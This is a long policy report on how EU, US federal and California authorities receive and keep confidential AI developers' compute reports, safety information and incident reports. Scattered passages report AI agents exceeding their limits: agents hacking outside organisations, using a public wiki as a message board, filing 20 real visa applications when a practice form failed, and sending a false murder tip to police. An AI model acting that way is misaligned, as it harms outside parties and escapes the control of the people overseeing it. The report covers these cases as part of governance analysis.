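The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each request was titled "Simple request for information", and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

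The Commission described the topics of its requests to AI developers but did not identify the companies. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the news site Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how these developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of released models. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

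On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also gave the number of companies only as "dozens". Virkkunen had told Euractiv that the Commission was not writing to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier later gave a similar account. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

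The press named two companies in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying the Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin, but the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes name neither company. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch or came later.

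Article 78 did not clearly require the Commission to keep the recipients' names secret, because the duty covers information that the Commission obtains, and the decision to question a company is the Commission's own. The Commission might have withheld the names to protect an investigation, or to avoid suggesting that a company had broken the law. But it has often named the companies it questions under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In October 2023, for example, it announced a request to X, formerly Twitter. The recipients of the AI requests can also identify themselves.

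The Commission has also been selective in what it discloses about incident reports. On 7 September 2026 it confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had reported an incident in which the company's agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and Cornelißen relays a report by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported on time. The Commission may have been protecting an investigation, but the date is hard to describe as a trade secret.

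Even if the public never learns of a request, the Commission can send a second one to a company that does not answer, and the company then risks a fine. The Commission can also fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, does not appear to have changed these arrangements. The European Commission marks new and amended passages in its online copy of the Act, and Article 52 has no such marks, so the duties to notify and to publish the list are the same as before. The Commission's summary of its original Omnibus proposal includes later deadlines for high-risk systems and lighter duties for smaller companies, but nothing on confidentiality. The proposal also had the AI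 Office supervise more of the AI systems built on general-purpose models, which would give it more company information to protect.

The Act also requires the Commission to adopt procedural rules for cases that could end in a fine. These rules rank below the Act, so they cannot remove the duty to publish the list or override Article 78. They could still affect the journalist in Lisbon, because tight restrictions on who can see an investigation file would give the Commission a better argument for presuming that everything in it is confidential, including a notification like Run B's.

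## How would the Commerce Department have protected compute reports?

The Commerce Department would have kept almost everything in a compute report from the public. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that makes it a crime to leak what companies report under it. The same protections cover the answers that AI developers gave in 2024 to a survey by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The department was much vaguer about how it would store the reports and share them with other agencies.

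### From executive order to unfinished rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models. Anyone with a large computing cluster would also have had to report its location and total computing power. The order gave the department 90 days, and BIS sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the start of the new requirement.

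A president generally needs authority from Congress to demand information from private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government question companies to find out whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in its proposed rule that makers of military equipment already used AI models, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well they could withstand attack.

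The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the January survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its press release for the proposed rule. The proposed rule appeared in full on 11 September 2024, and the comment period closed on 11 October. The Biden administration then had just over three months left in office and did not finish the rule.

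President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule would have added section 702.7 to BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys* regulations, but in the Code of Federal Regulations they still end at section 702.6. It is unclear whether BIS has formally withdrawn the proposal, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule imposes no duties.

The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but BIS still has the power to collect them under the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that delegates the president's authority. While the Act remains in force, BIS could send AI developers another mandatory survey under its existing regulations.

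### The confidentiality clause

Section 705 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, contains both the power to demand information and the duty to protect it. The protection in section 705(d) works as follows:

1. The government obtains information under section 705.
2. Either the president deems the information confidential, or the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment.
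3. Nobody may then publish or disclose it, unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense".
4. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

In practice, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), makes these decisions without the president's involvement. Under section 702.3 of the regulations, which BIS reproduces for companies it surveys, BIS deems every survey response confidential. A company may also request confidentiality. When BIS issued the regulations in 2015, it conceded in the Federal Register that such a request would probably be redundant, but it kept the option because the statute provides for it.

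The exception for national defence is narrower than the EU's test of an overriding public interest. The Under Secretary would have to find that secrecy itself was bad for national defence, so it would not be enough for BIS to think that the public deserved to know about a dangerous model. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security, so the Under Secretary could plausibly release a warning that thieves had taken the weights of Run B, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, and might use them to attack power stations.

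The criminal penalty applies only to wilful disclosure, so it would not cover an official who sent a report to the wrong address by mistake. The clause also gives a company no right to compensation if its report is disclosed. A company that wilfully refuses to answer a survey faces the same maximum penalty. A $10,000 fine would be trivial for a company that could afford Run B, but its executives might worry more about prison, and BIS can also ask a court to order an answer.

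BIS's regulations define "confidential" only by reference to the Defense Production Act. The word is also the name of the lowest of the three American levels of classified information, but the 2015 rule explicitly distinguishes BIS's use of it from classification. An official would not need a security clearance to read a report just because it was confidential in BIS's sense.

### A possible gap for the first email

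The proposed section 702.7 had no confidentiality clause of its own. BIS said in the rule's introduction that it would treat all information submitted under the rule as confidential under section 702.3. But section 702.3 covers information that companies submit "in response to a survey", which the regulations define as a questionnaire or other request for information.

The detailed answers that Run B's developer would have sent to BIS's questions clearly fit that definition. The earlier quarterly email fits less well, because the developer would have sent it before BIS asked that developer anything. This gap resembles the missing confidentiality clause in Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, and a court would probably have been just as reluctant to treat it as a loophole. The developer could have removed any doubt by asking for confidential treatment in the email, since the statute protects information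 when the supplier requests it.

### What a freedom-of-information request could have reached

If the rule had taken effect and a journalist in Chicago had asked BIS for its file on Run B, BIS would normally have had 20 working days to answer under the Freedom of Information Act, which people outside the United States can also use. If BIS had refused and then rejected her appeal, she could have sued. The judge would have decided afresh whether an exemption applied, and BIS would have had to prove that one did. A federal judge can also order an agency to release a document, whereas the EU's General Court can only annul a refusal.

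BIS would probably have started with exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects from disclosure. That statute must leave officials no discretion about withholding, set particular criteria for it, or refer to particular types of matters to withhold. Statutes passed since late October 2009 must also cite the exemption, but section 705(d) is much older, so it doesn't have to.

Section 705(d) is probably narrow enough to qualify under exemption 3, because it covers only information obtained under section 705, and officials must keep that information secret unless they make a specific finding about national defence. The journalist could still have argued that it is too open-ended, since the government can deem anything it obtains under section 705 confidential and a company can make any answer confidential just by asking. In 1975 the Supreme Court accepted an aviation statute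 that gave officials similarly broad discretion, but Congress rewrote exemption 3 the next year to undo the ruling.

Exemption 3 would have been very useful to BIS because BIS would have needed to show only that section 705(d) covered the information, not that releasing it would do any harm. It is uncertain whether a journalist could get Run B's compute figure in the EU after launch, but in the United States she almost certainly could not have obtained it from BIS.

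BIS could also have used exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from someone else. For decades, if a company had been forced to submit information, most courts let an agency withhold it only if release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in 2019, in a case over a request by the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, for the amount each shop received in food stamps. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

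Run B's compute figure would easily have met this test, because AI companies usually keep such figures secret and section 702.3 provides the assurance. A developer that published the figure could no longer claim to keep it private. A company that made only a rough disclosure, like Anthropic's about its 2026 Claude models, could still claim that the exact figures are confidential.

Exemption 4 is less reliable for safety information. In a 2023 case about the government's suppliers of an execution drug, a federal appeals court in Washington held that information is commercial only if it serves a commercial function or is commercial in nature, not merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A journalist could use the same reasoning to argue that a test of whether Run B helps people make a biological weapon is a safety finding, not commercial information. The developer would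 reply that it runs these tests to decide whether it can sell the model. Exemption 3 avoids the dispute because section 705(d) is not limited to commercial information.

Another weakness comes from a 2016 amendment that generally lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Some courts have required agencies to explain this harm when they use exemption 4, which brings back part of the test the Supreme Court rejected. The amendment does not apply to information covered by exemption 3.

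The journalist might have done better to ask for the list of companies that received the January 2024 survey. BIS drew up that list itself, so it did not obtain it from the companies under section 705, and exemption 4 does not obviously cover it either. BIS could still have objected that the list revealed which companies were planning powerful models, but this argument would be weak for companies that have since launched such models.

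### The Trade Secrets Act

Exemptions 3 and 4 do not themselves forbid BIS from releasing a record voluntarily, but the Trade Secrets Act prohibits most such releases of business information. It makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and many other kinds of company information unless the law authorises them to. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must also be dismissed.

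The two criminal laws overlap, but the Trade Secrets Act applies mainly to federal officers and employees, while section 705(d) applies to "any person". If BIS had hired an outside laboratory to check Run B's test results, a contractor who leaked them might have escaped the Trade Secrets Act but not section 705(d).

The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but the company can ask a court to block a planned release as unlawful agency action. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify a company before they release its confidential commercial information, which gives it a chance to sue. Run B's developer could therefore have delayed a release by suing, as PTC Therapeutics did in the EU.

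### Who else in government could have read the reports?

The proposed rule set no terms for sharing reports with other agencies. Section 705(d) bars officials from disclosing confidential information but does not specify whether giving it to another agency counts as disclosure.

The statute's history suggests that its ordinary ban on disclosure does not cover sharing with other federal agencies. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that banned disclosure of information the Office of Price Stabilization had collected during the Korean War "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress removed the paragraph in 1992, according to the U.S. Code. If the ordinary ban had already covered other agencies, Congress would not have needed to mention them. A developer could reply that the paragraph was only for emphasis.

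BIS's normal practice also suggests that it would have shared the reports with other agencies. It often surveys companies at the request of other agencies, such as the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA, and chooses the companies together with the agency that asked. Executive Order 14110 required companies to give their information to "the Federal Government", not only to the Commerce Department. Officials who received a report from BIS would still have had to protect it, because the Paperwork Reduction Act applies the same penalties for unlawful disclosure to the receiving agency.

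Developers might have worried more about how officials would use the reports. BIS's survey instructions promise that an individual response will not affect an organisation's eligibility for government funding. Yet BIS wanted the AI reports partly to find out which models were secure enough to build into products for national defence. A developer that reported poor security could reasonably have feared losing a Pentagon contract, even if nobody outside the government saw its answers.

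Under BIS's regulations, a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering a survey. Run B's developer might therefore have had to describe the data centre of a cloud company that rented it chips. The report would then have contained the cloud company's secrets as well as the developer's.

### Storage, and what commenters asked for

BIS acknowledged that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Under its draft, companies would email their six-month plans, and BIS would decide later how they should submit the detailed answers. In the proposal, BIS did not specify whether it would keep the results of bioweapons tests on a classified system or alongside routine surveys of manufacturers.

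The existing regulations set no cybersecurity standard for stored responses and do not require BIS to delete them, whereas Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires both protection and eventual deletion. BIS may therefore keep the 2024 survey responses for years, even though the executive order that prompted them has been revoked.

BIS planned to publish the comments on its proposal and was more specific about how to protect business secrets in them. Anyone who included such secrets had to send two versions, one marked as confidential and one for the public. BIS encouraged them to print and scan the public version, because readers can sometimes recover blacked-out text from a digital file.

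Some of the main comments dealt with other parts of the proposal. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the use of computing thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, submitted *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), which recommended fuller quarterly reports, a registry to track large collections of chips, and a confidential channel for workers at AI companies to report matters vital to national defence.

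IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* similarly asked for a voluntary reporting route for company staff and third parties. Section 705(d) could probably have protected their reports, because section 705 lets the government obtain information by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise", and whoever supplies it can ask for confidentiality. But an employer who guessed the source of a confidential report could still fire the worker, and section 705 has no protection against retaliation.

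### Did BIS publish anything from the 2024 survey?

BIS mentioned the survey in its press release and its proposed rule but gave no results, not even how many companies had answered. It is unclear whether BIS has published results elsewhere.

BIS did not explain where its estimate of zero to 15 companies came from, and a range that wide reveals almost nothing about any one company. When it compared the 10^26 threshold with models in use, it cited public research by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI models, rather than its own survey. It may have avoided the survey because the answers were confidential.

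The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) surveys of other industries can lead to public reports. Its *Industrial Base Surveys and Assessments* describes one survey, conducted with the Defense Department, on what it costs military programmes when parts and materials become hard to obtain. BIS planned to use the answers for a report like the one it had put on its website in 2010. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Department of War announced another survey, of about 500 manufacturing organisations, on additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

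With 500 respondents, BIS can publish totals and averages without revealing much about any one of them. This is much harder with a handful of AI developers. Suppose only two companies reported runs above 10^26, and BIS published their combined compute as 4.0 × 10^26 operations. Run B's developer would know its own share and could subtract it:

4.0 × 10^26 − 1.8 × 10^26 = 2.2 × 10^26 operations

If a published total covered only two companies, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. With three companies, each could work out only the sum of the other two figures, but neither figure could exceed that sum. For this reason, statistical agencies often refuse to publish totals that cover fewer than three companies or that one company dominates.

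A count can also reveal a company's plans. If BIS announced that one company planned to start a run above 10^26 in the next six months, competitors might well guess which. The count would be safer if BIS published it after the models had launched, or gave a range such as "fewer than five". BIS could also have published findings that reveal little about training, such as whether most developers had tested whether their models could help with biological weapons. Section 705(d) would not have ruled out such reports if readers could not work out any company's answers from them, but the proposal did not require BIS to write any.

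### The cloud-provider proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have covered some foreign developers that the other rule missed. The cloud company would have written the report about its customer, perhaps without knowing much about the model.

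This proposal rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on foreign threats, so section 705(d) would not have protected the reports. The department would have had to rely more on exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act. These could cover a cloud company's customer records, but they don't offer the blanket protection that BIS promised AI developers.

### What happens if the Defense Production Act expires?

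Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing it. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, it lapsed from October to November 2025. The following month, Congress renewed it until 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December, as ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reports.

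The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill that would give the Defense Production Act a longer extension, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

If the Act expires, section 705 lets the government keep collecting information for another two years, but it does not clearly extend the duty of confidentiality for those two years. The government could still prosecute someone who leaked a survey response before the expiry date, because the Act preserves liability for earlier offences. It is less clear whether a later leak would be a crime under section 705(d). A court might well read the duty as lasting too, because it would be odd for Congress to let officials demand secrets for two more years without requiring them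 to protect those secrets. Until Congress or a court settled the point, the companies that answered the 2024 survey would have to rely more on exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act, which do not expire with the Defense Production Act.

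## What replaced compute reporting in Washington, and how much of it is public?

No federal rule now requires developers to report their training runs. Instead, the Trump administration invites them to let the government test certain models shortly before release, under a framework it has refused to publish. Since October 2026 it has also told AI companies to report incidents involving their models, but it has not explained how it would punish a company that fails to do so.

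### A test of hacking ability instead of a compute threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to create:

- a classified benchmarking process, to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model"
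- a voluntary framework, through which developers can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government early access to it.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

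The order sets no compute threshold. If the model from Run A, the smaller of the two runs in the earlier examples, were very good at hacking, it could count as a covered model even though its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Having no threshold is an advantage, because some very capable models now fall below that figure. But the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so Run B's model could fall outside the framework even if it gave real help with building a biological weapon.

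A developer can also estimate its compute before training starts. With a classified benchmark, it has to ask the government whether its model is covered, because it cannot run the benchmark itself.

The government may therefore learn about a model much later than it would have under the Commerce proposal. Suppose Run B's developer planned the run by early April, trained the model from mid-June to late July, and intended to give it to trusted partners on 1 October. The Commerce proposal would have required a notice by 15 April. Under the order, the government's 30 days would begin around 1 September, more than a month after training finished. The developer could approach the government while the model was still under development but would not have to.

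The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss important risks if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also expects that companies taking part could face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests. The government might therefore still get some of the information the Commerce Department wanted, but only from companies that volunteer.

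### How the order protects what developers hand over

Under the order, access to a covered model is subject to "appropriate" confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections, as well as limits on use and disclosure. The order does not define any of these. The details are presumably in the framework, so a developer that has not seen it cannot know the terms on which it would be giving access to its model. The clause also does not mention the earlier step, when a developer asks whether its model is covered and may have to describe the model.

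Section 5 of the order rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government. If an official leaked Run B's secrets, the developer could not sue under the order. It would have to rely on any contract it had with the government or on general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would have protected compute reports, but it probably would not help here because the order does not rely on that Act.

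The government would also produce sensitive information of its own. If the NSA found that Run B's model could break into power stations, it would probably classify the result. The order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the developer might learn only part of the result and be unable to publish that part. A journalist would have little chance of getting the result, because a 1959 statute lets the NSA refuse requests for information about its activities.

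### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this to reporters on 3 August but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework with a selected group of technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. This may be because the framework does not apply to open-source models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as a review of models whose developers do not release their code, but excluded companies have no official text to check this against.

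In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, in a letter first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the coalition, which argued that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. A company that knows how the review works can plan a launch around it and line up trusted partners in advance, while a newcomer with an equally capable model may lose weeks finding out what the government wants.

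CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered and who had a copy.

### The Protect Democracy case

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Allen, who writes for the organisation, says it wanted information about the framework, its legal authority and the companies taking part. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes Protect Democracy calling the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

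The government responded within two weeks. It handed over 132 pages but redacted nearly all of their content, Marcus (2026) reported on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages revealed little more than that Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

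On the same day the parties filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four types of record:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full:

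| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government had to list the records it was withholding, and the list contains a few new facts. The earliest message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government was already clearing organisations for early access while it was still writing the rules. It pointed only to the draft executive order for the framework's legal authority, and it listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms.

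Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November, and it is unclear whether a court has ruled since.

### Would the exemptions hold up in court?

Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information, is probably the government's best argument for withholding the framework. The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and judges rarely overrule officials on such questions. But the executive order describes only the benchmarking process as classified, and the White House has discussed the framework with private companies. It may have dealt only with employees who had security clearances, or shown the companies a less detailed version. Even if some passages reveal classified benchmarks, the government must release any others it can reasonably separate from them, but it claims the seven-page framework contains no such passages.

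Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, and the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to invoke it. That Act protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences. It would fit a company's warning about a flaw in its software much better than a framework that officials wrote.

Exemption 5 covers privileged documents inside the government, and it fits the draft executive order well because officials wrote the draft before the president decided. The framework is harder to withhold under this exemption because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use the privilege for internal deliberations to hide the rules they actually apply. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. In 2013, however, a federal judge in Washington rejected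 such a claim for a presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had circulated widely within the government. That directive was unclassified, so the ruling would help Protect Democracy only if the group first defeated the government's exemption 1 claim.

The government has a stronger case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says it derived them from confidential customer lists received for national security purposes. Companies usually keep such lists private, which is most of what exemption 4 requires for commercial information. The case would be weaker for a partner that had announced its early access.

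### Secret submissions and secret rules

A journalist in the EU may never see Run B's compute figure, but she can read the threshold, the two-week deadline, the maximum fines and the confidentiality article. So she knows that Run B's developer had to notify the Commission, and she can ask whether it did. The Commerce Department would have kept almost every compute report secret, but it published its draft rule and invited public comment.

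Under Executive Order 14409, both the submissions and the detailed rules are secret. Outsiders cannot tell which models the government should review, so they cannot notice if it misses one or treats a favoured company more leniently. They also cannot judge whether developers' secrets are safe.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from it which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons do not obviously apply to the timetable for a review, the criteria for choosing trusted partners or the terms that protect a company's information.

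The government could reply that the framework is voluntary and so contains no binding rules. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so Allen's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products overstates the legal position. But companies may not feel free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which might make developers reluctant to decline a review.

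The Freedom of Information Act gives companies some protection against secret rules. Agencies must publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register. If an agency fails to publish a rule that it should have, it cannot penalise anyone for breaking that rule unless they actually knew about it in time. A small developer that had never seen the framework could therefore use this defence, but a large one that had attended the White House preview might not be able to.

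### What changed in October 2026

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for advanced AI. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the result as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

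Ten days later the administration took a stricter position. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

In response, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the demand applies to all AI companies but that the task force specified no penalties. The statement cites a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but no statute or regulation, so it is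 closer to a political demand than a legal duty, although companies that sell to the government have obvious reasons to comply. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the statement as the task force's first "action".

Conner's article on the "de facto" licensing system appeared four days after the statement, but it concerns the framework for reviewing models before release. The two policies are easy to confuse because both pressure companies without imposing a clear legal duty. A company that reports every incident promptly would still have to decide whether to submit its next model for review.

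The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a process for reporting incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published explicitly voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

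The guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that break the limits its operator set, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. This can happen during training, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The government could therefore learn about a model from an incident report long before the model's release, but only if a control incident had occurred.

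### Incident reports have little clear protection

The task force told Anthropic to provide "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", and did not promise to keep incident reports confidential. Anthropic published a report that day confirming several incidents, without going into detail about the government agencies involved.

Hoefer points out that a candid report could be as useful to someone suing or prosecuting a company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and in early October told the police, who criticised the delay. A full account of what engineers knew at each stage would help the government improve its guidance, but it could also help a court decide whether the company had been negligent.

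In November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of Emergent, a software company. Limiting liability could encourage reporting, but it would not by itself keep a report confidential or stop a private lawsuit. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

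As of December 2026, the federal arrangements are as follows:

| What the company provides | To whom | Is it compulsory? | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to a covered model | Federal agencies taking part in the review | No | "Appropriate" confidentiality, on unpublished terms |
| Customer lists used to choose trusted partners | Office of the National Cyber Director | No | The government claims exemptions 1, 3 and 4 |
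| Reports of incidents | Federal officials, through a process Michael is designing | The task force insists on it but has named no penalty | No promise of confidentiality in its statement |
| Reports of control incidents and near-misses | NIST, NSA and CISA | No | Possibly the 2015 cybersecurity Act, for information about threats |

None of the published documents requires a company to disclose its training compute.

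### Bills in Congress

If Congress put the review into a statute, the main rules would have to be public. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.
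- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

The American AI Security Act of September 2026 would also put notification into statute.

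The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bringing back compute reporting. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve or the "inputs" to their development. Compute is an obvious input, and officials could hardly enforce a limit on it without knowing how much a developer used. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues do not discuss how the bills would protect companies' information. The wording would matter a great deal, because if a new statute did not cite exemption 3, reports made under it would depend mainly on exemption 4 for confidentiality, and exemption 4 is less reliable for safety findings. The SAFE AI Act's use of evaluators could also reduce the number of documents that anyone can request. If an evaluator read Run B's training records at the developer's office and left them there, the documents would probably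 never become government records.

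## What does California receive in confidence?

Under SB 53, AI developers send California summaries of the risks of using their own models internally, and reports of critical safety incidents. Employees can also report dangers and violations. The public cannot get any of these documents on request. From 2027 the state must produce annual statistics on the incidents and the employee reports, but not on the internal-use summaries. In the law's first year, developers did not have to report the best-known AI incidents to California because the law did not cover them.

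| Filing | Who sends it | Who receives it | Annual statistics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Developers with a frontier model and revenue above $500 million | Cal OES | No |
| Critical safety incident report | Any frontier developer, or a member of the public | Cal OES, or another authority in an emergency | From 2027 |
| Employee report | Staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | The Attorney General or a federal authority | From 2027 |

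### Summaries of internal-use risk

AI companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, for example to write code or run experiments. A developer's public transparency report is not due until release, so a confidential summary may be the first thing California learns about the model's dangers.

The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

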